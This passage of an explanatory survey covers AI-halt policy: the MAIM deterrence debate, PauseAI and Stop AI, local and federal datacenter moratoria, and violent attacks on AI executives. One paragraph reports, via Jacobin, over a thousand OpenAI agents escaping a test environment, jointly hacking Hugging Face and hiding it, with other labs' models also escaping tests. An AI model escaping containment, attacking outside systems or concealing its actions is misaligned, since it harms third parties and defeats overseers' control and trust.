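David Abecassis, who later helped draft MIRI's agreement, tested the proposal against deterrence theory in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). Deterrence by denial discourages an action by making it more likely to fail, as when a country arms an ally to make an invasion harder. Deterrence by punishment discourages an action by leaving the aggressor worse off even if the action succeeds, for instance through economic sanctions. Sabotaging an AI project is denial, while attacking a country's other assets in response to the project is punishment.

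Abecassis listed seven conditions that a deterrent should meet. The answers below also take account of Hendrycks and Khoja's reply.

| Condition | Does MAIM meet it? |
|---|---|
| A rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line | Perhaps, but the rival may cross it very late |
| The other side can monitor the line | Not reliably without inspections |
| The other side can communicate the line clearly | Only roughly |
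| It is able to carry out its threat | It can cause delays but probably cannot stop a project |
| It is willing to carry out its threat | Probably for covert action, doubtfully for strikes on a nuclear power |
| The threatened cost outweighs the possible gain | Probably not, if the cost is only a delay |
| The rival's leaders respond to costs and benefits | Probably |

Hendrycks's main example of a red line is thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that this is about as late as a red line could be drawn. A company that already uses AI to write its software could quickly switch the same systems to AI research, and a rival would have little time to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would be enough time to respond, and that inspections could support earlier red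 lines.

The second difficulty is "salami slicing", in which a government advances in steps so small that none justifies a response. If AI did half of a laboratory's research one year, 70% the next and 90% the year after, no single day would look like a reason to risk a war. Monitoring is harder still because even the companies, which know more than a foreign intelligence agency does, cannot fully predict what their models will be able to do, and they can improve a model considerably after training it.

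Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a deterrent can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test where that threshold lies. The comparison only partly supports the argument. Everyone would notice a cyberattack that blacked out a country, even if nobody had defined the threshold beforehand, but a government making threats over automated research may not know whether its rival has crossed the line.

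Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept them. MIRI calls this circular, because a government needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but can't get them without a convincing threat. It could threaten other targets, such as ordinary datacenters or assets outside AI, but the other side might well treat that as blackmail.

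MIRI questions how well states could sabotage a rival's AI projects, partly because the cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have. Developers might notice interference with a training run and return to an earlier version of the model, and a country with many sites is unlikely to lose them all at once. Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise how exposed today's AI companies are, with billions of dollars of equipment in huge buildings and poor protection of their secrets. Both accounts could be accurate, since sabotage may be easy to carry out but delay the rival by only a few months.

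A few months matter a great deal in the sixth condition, which compares the threat of sabotage with the value of a monopoly. Suppose leaders would gain G from a monopoly and lose L if sabotage defeated their project, and that sabotage succeeds with probability q. On a simple calculation, they go ahead when (1 − q) × G is greater than q × L. If they value the monopoly at ten times what they stand to lose, sabotage has to succeed at least about 91% of the time to deter them. MIRI concludes that a state would probably have to threaten punishment as well as sabotage, and that this is more likely to lead to war.

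Leaders do not usually decide by expected value alone. Many would avoid a gamble with a large chance of an expensive failure even if the expected value favoured it, which makes MAIM more plausible. But leaders who believe a rival is about to dominate them may take risks they would normally reject.

MIRI suggests fixing this by drawing the red lines much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large datacenters. Satellites and inspectors can detect these more easily than research progress. But states would lose some of the benefits of advanced AI, and the result would be much closer to the halt Yudkowsky demanded in TIME than to the standoff Hendrycks and colleagues proposed.

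### The comparison with nuclear weapons

In the Cold War, a government could usually recognize a nuclear attack, would probably see it coming and would know who had launched it. It could also expect enough of its own weapons to survive for a devastating reply. Both sides understood this. Wildeford and Delaney find that MAIM lacks most of these features, and add that the state facing sabotage may deter it with threats of its own. In 2018, the first Trump administration declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders who read that might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war.

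Michael Mazarr, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, made a related criticism, which Mazarr restates in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. They fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each government watches the other with near paranoia. They also doubt that the threat would deter anyone, because a government would lose its AI project whether it gave the project up or a rival wrecked it.

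Hendrycks and Khoja think these critics are judging MAIM by the wrong standard. MAD depends on retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM states act before a rival has superintelligence, so it does not matter whether anyone could retaliate afterwards. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They also say that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs make a race to superintelligence dangerous with or without MAIM, and that their proposals at least give states a way to communicate before they attack. A government determined to race no matter what would have to spend money on protection that it could otherwise have spent on research.

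That reply answers several points about retaliation, but it makes the problem of timing worse. A country with a secure nuclear arsenal can wait to check whether an alarm is false, because it can still retaliate later. Under MAIM, a country that waits may find that its rival already has superintelligence and can block any attack. Mazarr makes this point in saying that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first.

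In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate, Delaney gave numerical estimates for the main steps. He assumed that the United States led and that China was deciding whether to intervene.

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | About 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
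| If both happen, the United States backs down and does not risk a world war | About 60% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25% for the whole sequence. They are one analyst's guesses, and Delaney notes that they influence each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight. A 25% chance is still high for something that could involve a confrontation between nuclear powers, although it is low for a plan that is supposed to prevent one country from building superintelligence alone.

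Delaney also distinguishes whether MAIM will happen from whether it should. People who agree on every fact about sabotage could still disagree about whether it should. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause may accept a serious risk of war to get one. Someone who thinks alignment is likely to succeed anyway, or who fears nuclear winter more, will want to avoid provoking either side.

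### When a rival begins to automate its research

If Chinese intelligence officers saw signs that an American company had handed most of its AI research to its own models, they could count large datacenters, estimate their electricity use, track chip purchases and see which scientists had changed jobs. None of this would directly show what the chips were doing, because the same machines can run automated AI researchers or chatbot conversations, and the buildings look the same from outside. To find out, China would need a source inside the company or permission to inspect it.

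In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold adds that better methods can matter as much as more chips and are harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had developed far more cheaply than leading American ones, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues more generally that rivals may not recognize the critical threshold before someone reaches superintelligence.

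Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms. For example, there might be a 10% chance that the company has automated its research. If Chinese analysts would detect this 90% of the time, and would wrongly report it 10% of the time when it was not true, then a government that responded to an alarm with sabotage would have even odds of targeting a company that had done nothing unusual.

China's first step would probably be a private warning and a request for access. American officials might agree, but an inspector who can tell whether a company has automated its research may also learn how to copy it. AI Frontiers raises the same problem with espionage, since a spy sent to check on progress can also steal the results. American officials might also think China was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them.

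If the warning failed, China could try covert sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja say this can deter a project even if nobody knows who did it, because the company's managers learn that they cannot count on finishing. They also say early attacks can show a rival that it has crossed a line. Secret sabotage is not very good at doing both, because if engineers blame a failure on bad luck or faulty software, no American official learns that a line was crossed. An open cyberattack would be clearer, but the American government would then have to decide how to respond.

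At higher levels of escalation, China would be considering strikes on American soil. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that improving security could push states towards this point. If frontier AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile attacks alone, which they regard as dangerously unstable. Strikes on Amazon datacenters in 2026 showed that such buildings can become military targets, but this does not mean that international law would permit a preventive strike.

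Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research. Many leaders may still think of superintelligence as science fiction. But the three think this could change if one country's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States risked nuclear war to keep the Soviet Union from gaining an advantage. They also warn that a war over Taiwan could begin for other reasons, and that fear of falling behind in AI could make both sides less willing to compromise.

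If China did act, it would most likely gain time. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in early 2025, so a six-month delay could close that gap. But the United States could retaliate against Chinese projects, which would slow both countries down. Abecassis reports that in exercises where people play the American and Chinese governments, the players often sabotage each other's projects repeatedly, and AI development continues at a slower pace. He had not seen a game in which sabotage stopped development, though he acknowledges that his sample is small.

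The delay would be more useful if the two governments spent it negotiating. Delaney thinks the United States would be much more likely to accept limits if China offered to accept them too. An American president could then say that the country was slowing down for its own safety, which is easier to defend at home than giving in to a threat. If China kept building while it sabotaged American projects, the United States would probably escalate.

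### Resilience and reassurance

Several researchers proposed alternatives in 2026. Mazarr recommends that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, stay roughly level in AI, and make their societies better able to withstand accidents and attacks. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy does not aim to win the AI race or slow it down.

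These plans conflict with MAIM. Mazarr would disperse, conceal and defend AI infrastructure so that nobody could gain by attacking it, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want it to remain visible and vulnerable. They disagree because they expect AI to develop differently. Mazarr thinks superintelligence will arrive through many small advances, unevenly across fields, so no country will suddenly be able to dominate the rest. If he is right, states have little reason to strike. But if a recursion can turn a short lead into a huge one, a rival should fear a well-protected project. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that the early stages of such a process are arguably visible already, given how much AI engineering now relies on AI coding agents. That makes gradual progress harder to assume, though it does not prove that a sudden leap is coming.

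Patell and Guest look for ways the United States could convince rivals that it would not use superintelligence to destroy or overthrow them. It could make public promises that would damage it to break, or instruct its AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty. They acknowledge two serious difficulties: breaking a promise might do little harm to a country with overwhelming power, and a future president may not share the present one's intentions. But even partial reassurance could keep rivals from attacking, because they are probably unsure whether a monopoly is possible or whether the United States will get one. Hendrycks and Khoja say that states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence. Patell and Guest reply that Hendrycks and Khoja have not considered whether a state could deliberately build that trust.

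Other work uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others choose. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a series of interactions between the United States and China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) examines when two self-interested states would choose to pause, which depends on how they rank the possible outcomes. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, the race might end in war or a loss of control, so each state would prefer to pause if it could be confident that the other would too.

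A simple example shows how threats and reassurance could work together. Suppose a state gets 4 points if both countries pause, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it pauses while the other races. It does better to pause only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to pause. If the threat of sabotage makes racing worth half a point less, whatever the other country does, that threshold falls to 25%. Inspections could make the state more confident that the other country will pause, and a credible threat would lower the confidence it needs. But a threat that convinced the state that the other side was preparing for war could easily make it less willing to pause.

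## Moratoria on new datacenters and the protest movements

Treaties and deterrence leave the decision to a few officials in Washington and Beijing. Other opponents of AI have tried to pressure or bypass those officials through street protests, local ballots and bills in Congress. These opponents belong to two movements that began separately. One is made up of people who fear that AI will kill everyone, and the other of people who live near datacenters, or share a power grid with them, and mostly want construction stopped. During 2026, the two movements began working with the same politicians and supporting the same bill.

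### PauseAI

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he took the name from the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter and that the institute is now the group's largest single funder. PauseAI held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels and now has local chapters around the world. Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, leads a separate American organisation, PauseAI US.

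PauseAI (2024) calls for a treaty, signed by every UN member, that would ban training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless their safety can be guaranteed. An agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would have to approve large training runs and the release of new models. A model would count as more powerful than GPT-4 if it had more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or seemed likely to outperform GPT-4. The computation limit is ten times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, but about a fiftieth of what was used to train Grok 4. Specialised systems, such as those that help doctors find cancer in images, would be exempt.

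PauseAI sets no end date for its pause. It accepts that the alignment problem may be unsolvable, in which case it would never allow the training to resume. Even if researchers solved the problem, PauseAI would want strong democratic control over any superintelligence. It also suggests limiting the publication of better training methods and the improvement of chips, because these advances might one day let someone train a dangerous model on home computers. Its proposal is much closer to MIRI's halt than to the six-month pause in the open letter.

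PauseAI thinks that the United States, or even California, could and should begin a pause at once. But its *Theory of Change* says the group does not expect any company or country to pause alone, since each would lose money or power to its rivals. Its protests are therefore meant to win public support for a treaty. The proposal treats datacenters mainly as places to inspect. PauseAI uses only lawful methods, such as demonstrations and meetings with members of Congress, and Elmore says it vets its volunteers.

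### Stop AI and civil disobedience

Two early members, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, wanted to break the law peacefully. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. In 2024 they founded Stop AI in the San Francisco Bay Area, where several leading AI companies have offices. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) contrasts the group with the rest of the AI safety movement, whose members have traditionally worked with laboratories and think tanks and worried about being taken seriously.

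Stop AI also wants much more than PauseAI does, as a comparison of their proposals shows.

| | PauseAI | Stop AI |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A global pause until AI is safe and under democratic control | A permanent ban on AI smarter than humans |
| Existing models as capable as GPT-4 | No demand to destroy them | Governments should destroy them |
| Limit on training | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP at first, then 10¹² |
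| Methods | Lawful protest and lobbying | Lawful protest, plus blockades and other nonviolent lawbreaking |
| Other countries | A treaty among all UN members | Win in the United States, then help people in China and Russia to resist |

Stop AI wants governments to destroy AI models, which are computer files. The buildings and chips could survive, but officials would track the hardware as they track nuclear supplies and deny it to anyone who tried to build general-purpose AI. Stop AI also wants governments to ban all AI-generated text, images, audio and video. A new federal agency would enforce the rules, and its staff would have to believe that controlling a smarter-than-human AI is impossible, which would exclude most alignment researchers.

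The lower training limit looks like a mistake. A single chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would reach 10¹² in 2.5 milliseconds. Stop AI compares the limit to Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but its figure for Watson is a speed, while a training limit counts total operations. Taken literally, the rule would outlaw almost every useful neural network, including the cancer detectors that PauseAI would leave alone. Stop AI does accept very large losses, writing that "infrastructure collapse is better than human extinction".

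Stop AI wants a permanent ban because it believes no experiment could ever prove that such an AI would stay safe forever. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), one of the group's organisers defends its claim that the chance of extinction is above 99%. He or she argues that machines need conditions deadly to humans, that the machines best at maintaining and copying themselves will spread, and that no control system can hold this back indefinitely. A commenter replied that only a fringe minority believes such a figure, even among people worried about AI. The lack of proof that AI would stay safe is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't by itself show that disaster is nearly certain, so the figure depends on the much more speculative argument about how machines would evolve.

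The same post announced a sit-in at the gate of OpenAI's San Francisco office on 21 October 2024. The protesters expected the police to arrest them, and planned to return after each release until a court kept them in jail to await trial. They would then plead necessity, a defence for people who break the law in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. Climate activists have used it with mixed results. Police arrested several members for blocking OpenAI's doors, and in November 2025 someone working for their defence served Sam Altman with a subpoena on stage at a San Francisco theatre. The next month Reichstadter went to jail for allegedly breaking a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises.

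Stop AI has claimed that a small group could "very easily" stop the development of smarter-than-human AI by repeatedly blocking the entrances of offices and datacenters. This is hard to believe, since engineers can work from home and the chips keep running during a blockade. The organiser had more modest aims, and hoped to be "a thorn in OpenAI's side" and to draw public attention. The organiser wrote that stopping AI would take many communities acting together to restrict its data, uses and hardware.

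Stop AI's written plan is to draw 3.5% of the population into peaceful protest, or about 12 million people in the United States. The figure comes from research on campaigns to overthrow governments and may not apply to a campaign to ban a technology. The group promises never to turn violent. It removed both founders in 2025, and one of them, Kirchner, had reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence before he disappeared.

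### Residents against datacenters

People who oppose a datacenter near their home expect higher electricity bills, noise from fans and generators, heavy water use and lost farmland, in return for few permanent jobs. They usually have no view on superintelligence. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility costs and pollution, and a fight that Black environmental organisers had waged for years. Similar campaigns have taken place in Marseille, France, and Visakhapatnam, India. Supporters point to construction work, investment and property taxes, which can be a large sum for a small county.

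American voters decided 41 local measures on datacenters in 10 states on 3 November 2026, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The side opposed to datacenters won all but one. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Five Ohio communities, including Piqua and Urbana, approved outright bans. Four others banned datacenters that use more than 25 megawatts. Voters in one Wisconsin community required a public vote on any development costing more than $450 million. The opponents' one loss was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

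These results show how unpopular datacenters have become, but they are less sweeping than they appear from the score. Some of the measures were only advisory. Places that put the question on the ballot were probably already more hostile than average, and voters give up little by banning datacenters where no company planned to build. A 25-megawatt limit also makes more sense for protecting a neighbourhood than for preventing dangerous AI. A site just under the limit could hold more than 10,000 modern AI chips, hundreds of times the number that MIRI's draft would let anyone keep outside monitored sites.

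State politicians have responded to voters' opposition to datacenters. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide moratorium in July 2026, pausing some environmental permits for datacenters able to use 50 megawatts or more. In August, the governor of Texas paused approvals pending an audit of connections to the state's grid. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that Texas Democrats campaigned against datacenters in races at every level. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat, wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for datacenters, which may cost Texas $3.3 billion. An organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters had noticed the state giving billions to datacenters while it closed their schools.

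In its appeal *Congress: No New Data Centers!*, the campaign group Food & Water Watch asks supporters to tell their representatives that datacenters strain water supplies, raise energy bills and worsen climate change, and that construction should stop nationwide until comprehensive regulations are in place. The group says that AI in the United States could come to use as much electricity as 28 million households.

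On 13 November 2026 the group, which campaigns for clean water and safe food, extended its objections beyond datacenters to what AI does. *It's Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI* (Schlosberg and Jones, 2026), published on the group's website, warned that American companies' progress in AI threatens the economy and democracy as well as the planet.

### The federal moratorium bill

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, began calling for a national moratorium in late 2025. When Denver announced its own in February 2026, Sanders agreed in a statement with local officials about land, water and electricity costs but said there were other concerns. On 25 March he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced the House version in June. It had nine Democratic co-sponsors,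 according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

The bill opens with warnings from AI researchers and executives. Most concern jobs, but Sanders also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, who puts the chance that AI will "wipe us out" at 10 to 20 percent. Sanders also cites the 2023 pause letter and a later call by Hinton and others to prohibit superintelligence. The critical essay *Pausing isn't policy*, published in Asterisk, notes that legislators in at least 12 states had introduced moratoria by then, and that Sanders was one of the few to justify his on AI safety grounds.

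His bill is stricter than most local moratoria. It covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale", and any site above 20 megawatts that has the dense racks or liquid cooling typical of AI. Companies could not start building such sites, finish those under construction, or upgrade existing datacenters. The bill does not define "upgrading", but it counts server racks as part of a datacenter, so a court might well rule that companies could not replace old chips with faster ones. On that reading, the country's AI computing power would stop growing almost immediately.

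To lift the moratorium, Congress would have to pass laws that ensure all of the following:

- Federal officials review AI products before release, to confirm that they are safe and effective and do not threaten the well-being of working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Workers share in the wealth from AI, and government policies prevent it from displacing them.
- New datacenters do not raise anyone's electricity bill, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They create union jobs, and the communities they affect can refuse them.

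One of these laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. The list reflects both movements, but only one item addresses the fear of extinction. The review covers products before release, so a company could still train a dangerous model in an existing datacenter and use it internally. The Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on each site's water and energy use, noise, wages and other matters. The reports would not have to include how many chips a site has or what its owner trains on them, which inspectors under MIRI's treaty would most need to know.

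The export clause would require the Secretary of Commerce to block shipments of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI use to any country without comparable laws. Those laws include sharing AI wealth with the public and guaranteeing union jobs in datacenters, so hardly any country would qualify, and the ban would apply to allies as well as China. It would also keep American companies from avoiding the moratorium by shipping their chips to datacenters abroad.

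In March the Associated Press judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber, in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), which PBS published. No committee has voted on it. The midterm elections have since given Democrats a large majority in the House and control of the Senate. On 17 November, several current and incoming House Democrats called for the bill's passage at an event that Food & Water Watch hosted outside the Capitol, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). One was Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the committee that sets the terms for most House votes. The bill will lapse in early January unless Congress acts first, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. President Trump, whose administration has pushed for more datacenters, could veto it.

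In September 2026, Sanders proposed a second bill, with Representative Greg Casar of Texas, that deals with AI systems directly. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. People who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison, whereas the datacenter bill sets no fines or prison terms. The Act's definition of superintelligence includes any system that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. This is much looser than the usual meaning, and a regulator might apply it to models that companies already sell.

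Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that some employees of AI companies endorsed that bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. Opposition to datacenters is more bipartisan. Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, both oppose them, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

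### Whether local opposition slows AI

AI developers get more computing power by filling new datacenters with chips, and a town can refuse to let them build. In 2025, local opposition delayed or cancelled American datacenter projects worth $156 billion. People who want to halt AI development therefore have a reason to welcome help from local residents, even if those residents only care about the noise.

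Delayed projects often reappear, though. After officials in the Arizona cities of Goodyear and Buckeye blocked the rezoning for a $14 billion project, the developer withdrew it and later announced a revised version near Buckeye's airport, with the mayor's support. When computing power grows fast, even a substantial loss of capacity causes little delay. Suppose a developer's computing power would grow fivefold a year, the recent rate for training frontier models. If local refusals reduced its planned capacity by a tenth, it would fall about three and a half weeks behind, or about five months if they reduced it by half. A national freeze would have a much larger effect, because the gap between planned and actual capacity would widen every year.

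Yudkowsky objects that a datacenter abroad, for example in Iceland, is just as dangerous as one at home. By the same reasoning, if a town in Ohio refuses a datacenter and the company builds it in Texas or Norway instead, the town's residents avoid the noise but still face the same risk of extinction.

A similar objection applies to a national moratorium. *Sanders’s data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* expresses the same fear of extinction but argues that an American moratorium would not slow China. If someone is going to build powerful AI, it argues, it would be better for that to be a company with alignment researchers, in a country with a free press and accountable leaders. It also warns that the moratorium could set back the campaign for a treaty, because the public does not really associate datacenter bans with extinction.

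The export clause partly addresses this. One reply to the critical essay in Asterisk called the bill, with its chip controls, the closest thing to a pause that anyone in office was offering. The reply came months before Sanders and Casar proposed an actual pause. It also rejected the fear that an export ban would only push China to make its own chips, since China is already trying as hard as it can and experts think it is years from catching up.

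That seems right. If the United States stopped building and stopped supplying everyone else, it would slow AI in far more places than any town or state could. But China would keep the chips it already has, along with any it makes or smuggles in, and American companies could keep training in their existing datacenters and looking for methods that need less computation. Yudkowsky's objection therefore still applies to the federal bill, though much less strongly than to a local ban. The bill might gain time to negotiate a treaty, if China did not use that time to catch up.

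### The dispute on the left

Many opponents of datacenters distrust the people who warn about extinction, partly because some of the loudest warnings come from the companies that build datacenters. In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk all called for AI development to slow down. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, an essay for The Intercept, Lennard (2026) finds it suspicious that the executives began warning of extinction just as people across the political spectrum were uniting against datacenters and AI in classrooms. She argues that, whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid discussing the harm their products already do. She adds that the people who profit from the AI boom are likely to profit from investment in AI safety as well.

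Leigh Phillips replied three days later in Jacobin with *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). Phillips takes the suspicion seriously and traces it to "criti-hype", a term the scholar Lee Vinsel coined in 2021 for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps sell it. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna apply the idea to AI in their 2025 book *The AI Con*, where they describe language models as little more than elaborate autocomplete. Phillips grants that Silicon Valley oversold cryptocurrency and the metaverse, and that earlier predictions of doom came to nothing. But he points out that there was a real wolf in the story of the boy who cried wolf, so past false alarms don't rule out a real danger.

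Phillips cites recent events. More than a thousand OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment, worked together to hack the AI company Hugging Face and tried to hide what they were doing. Anthropic and Meta then admitted that their models had also escaped from tests. Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from Anthropic and said that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, adding, "This is not a marketing stunt."

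Phillips is more convincing about whether the danger is real. Lennard's case is about motives, but an executive can profit from a true warning. Whether language models understand anything also doesn't matter if they can break into a company's computers. These points don't prove that extinction is likely, but they make it hard to dismiss the subject as advertising. Lennard is more persuasive about political attention. Politicians can hold only so many hearings, and a company would probably rather discuss a hypothetical superintelligence than its gas turbines.

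So far, concern about extinction does not seem to have weakened the campaign against datacenters. Sanders addressed both issues in one bill, and Food & Water Watch took up advanced AI while still demanding a moratorium. Other critics on the left think the bill is too timid. ZNetwork's *Is the AI Industry Reformable* calls such moratoria minor reforms that will at best slow the industry. From a more moderate position, Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that a moratorium works only if officials use the time to collect data and cooperate with companies and residents.

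The alliance may be harder to keep together once someone offers a compromise. A company that built its own clean power plant, recycled its water and hired union workers would satisfy many of the neighbours, and could then train any model it liked. MIRI's treaty would stop the training of more powerful models but let existing datacenters keep running under inspection, making as much noise and using as much electricity as before.

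## Unlawful attacks and why most advocates of a halt reject them

Most people in these movements rely on ballots, lobbying and peaceful protest. But since late 2025, several violent incidents or threats have targeted AI companies and people who support datacenters. Only some have a known link to the fear that AI will cause human extinction. The main groups that campaign for a halt have condemned the violence. Some critics reply that anyone who really expected AI to kill everyone would approve of the violence.

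### Sam Kirchner's disappearance

In November 2025, Sam Kirchner quarrelled with other Stop AI organisers over the message for a demonstration. Stop AI says he then assaulted Matthew Hall, its recently elected leader, who would not give him access to the group's money. According to Hall, Kirchner apologised the next day but said he no longer believed in nonviolence. Stop AI expelled him and told the police it was worried about what he might do.

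On Friday 21 November, Stop AI members found Kirchner's home in Oakland unlocked and empty. One activist quoted by Techdirt said he had left his laptop and phone behind. Stop AI warned the security teams of the large AI companies, and someone called the police about a man threatening to hurt people near OpenAI's offices. WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* reported that OpenAI told employees to stay inside and to take off their badges when they left.

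Nobody attacked the offices, and it is unclear what Kirchner threatened to do. Goldman reports that callers told the police he planned to "murder people" at several OpenAI offices. According to a police radio recording, he might have bought weapons. Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat and had not believed he had a weapon. Kirchner was still missing in July 2026 and has not given his own account. Friends said he often talked about AI killing his sister, and that his belief that human life was coming to an end had put him under great strain.

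### The firebomb at Sam Altman's home

Before dawn on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco and set part of a gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. Police later arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors say he tried to break in and told security guards that he wanted to burn the building down and kill everyone inside.

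He faces eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*. Federal prosecutors have also charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. A judge later refused to release him before trial, saying that he might well be seriously mentally ill but that the public needed protection.

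This case has the clearest link to the fear of extinction. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that, according to authorities, Moreno-Gama had written about AI's danger to humanity and travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman. Prosecutors say he was carrying an anti-AI document that listed the names and addresses of other AI executives and investors.

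His lawyers don't deny that he worried about AI. One of them, quoted in Newsday, said he had publicly supported "peaceful measures" against the danger, and blamed the attack on a mental health crisis. The defence says he had acute psychosis at the time and had started seeing a psychiatrist in February. The prosecutor answered that he had planned the attack for weeks. Both sides could be right, because people with psychosis can make plans, and their delusions can grow out of a fear that many healthy people share.

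In June, police were looking for a young woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel on his behalf. They thought she might have helped him, according to Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026). On 8 July, a court heard that his diagnosis qualified him for diversion, under which a defendant can receive treatment instead of standing trial. His lawyer said the defence was not pursuing diversion for now. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Prosecutors use such a hearing to show that they have enough evidence for a trial.

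### Attackers with other motives

In the same week as the attack on Altman's house, someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported datacenter development. It was unclear at the time whether the shooting had anything to do with AI. Even if the shooter was angry about a datacenter, the motive may have been only electricity bills or noise.

In September 2026, intruders ransacked an AI laboratory and left graffiti urging people to burn datacenters. Their motive is unclear from the slogan alone, which could have been written by someone who feared human extinction, an angry neighbour or an opponent of modern technology in general.

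That last kind of opposition is much older than AI. Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who has written a book on anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that such extremists see technology as a single system of interdependent parts. They want to get rid of the system, and for many people AI now represents everything they fear about it. Advocates of a halt usually want only to stop companies from building more powerful general-purpose AI.

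Lubrano warns against treating these groups as one movement. He also thinks governments and companies should listen to AI's critics, and cites the Luddites, English textile workers who attacked machinery in the nineteenth century. In his account, they objected to how machines were disrupting their lives and became violent after nobody listened.

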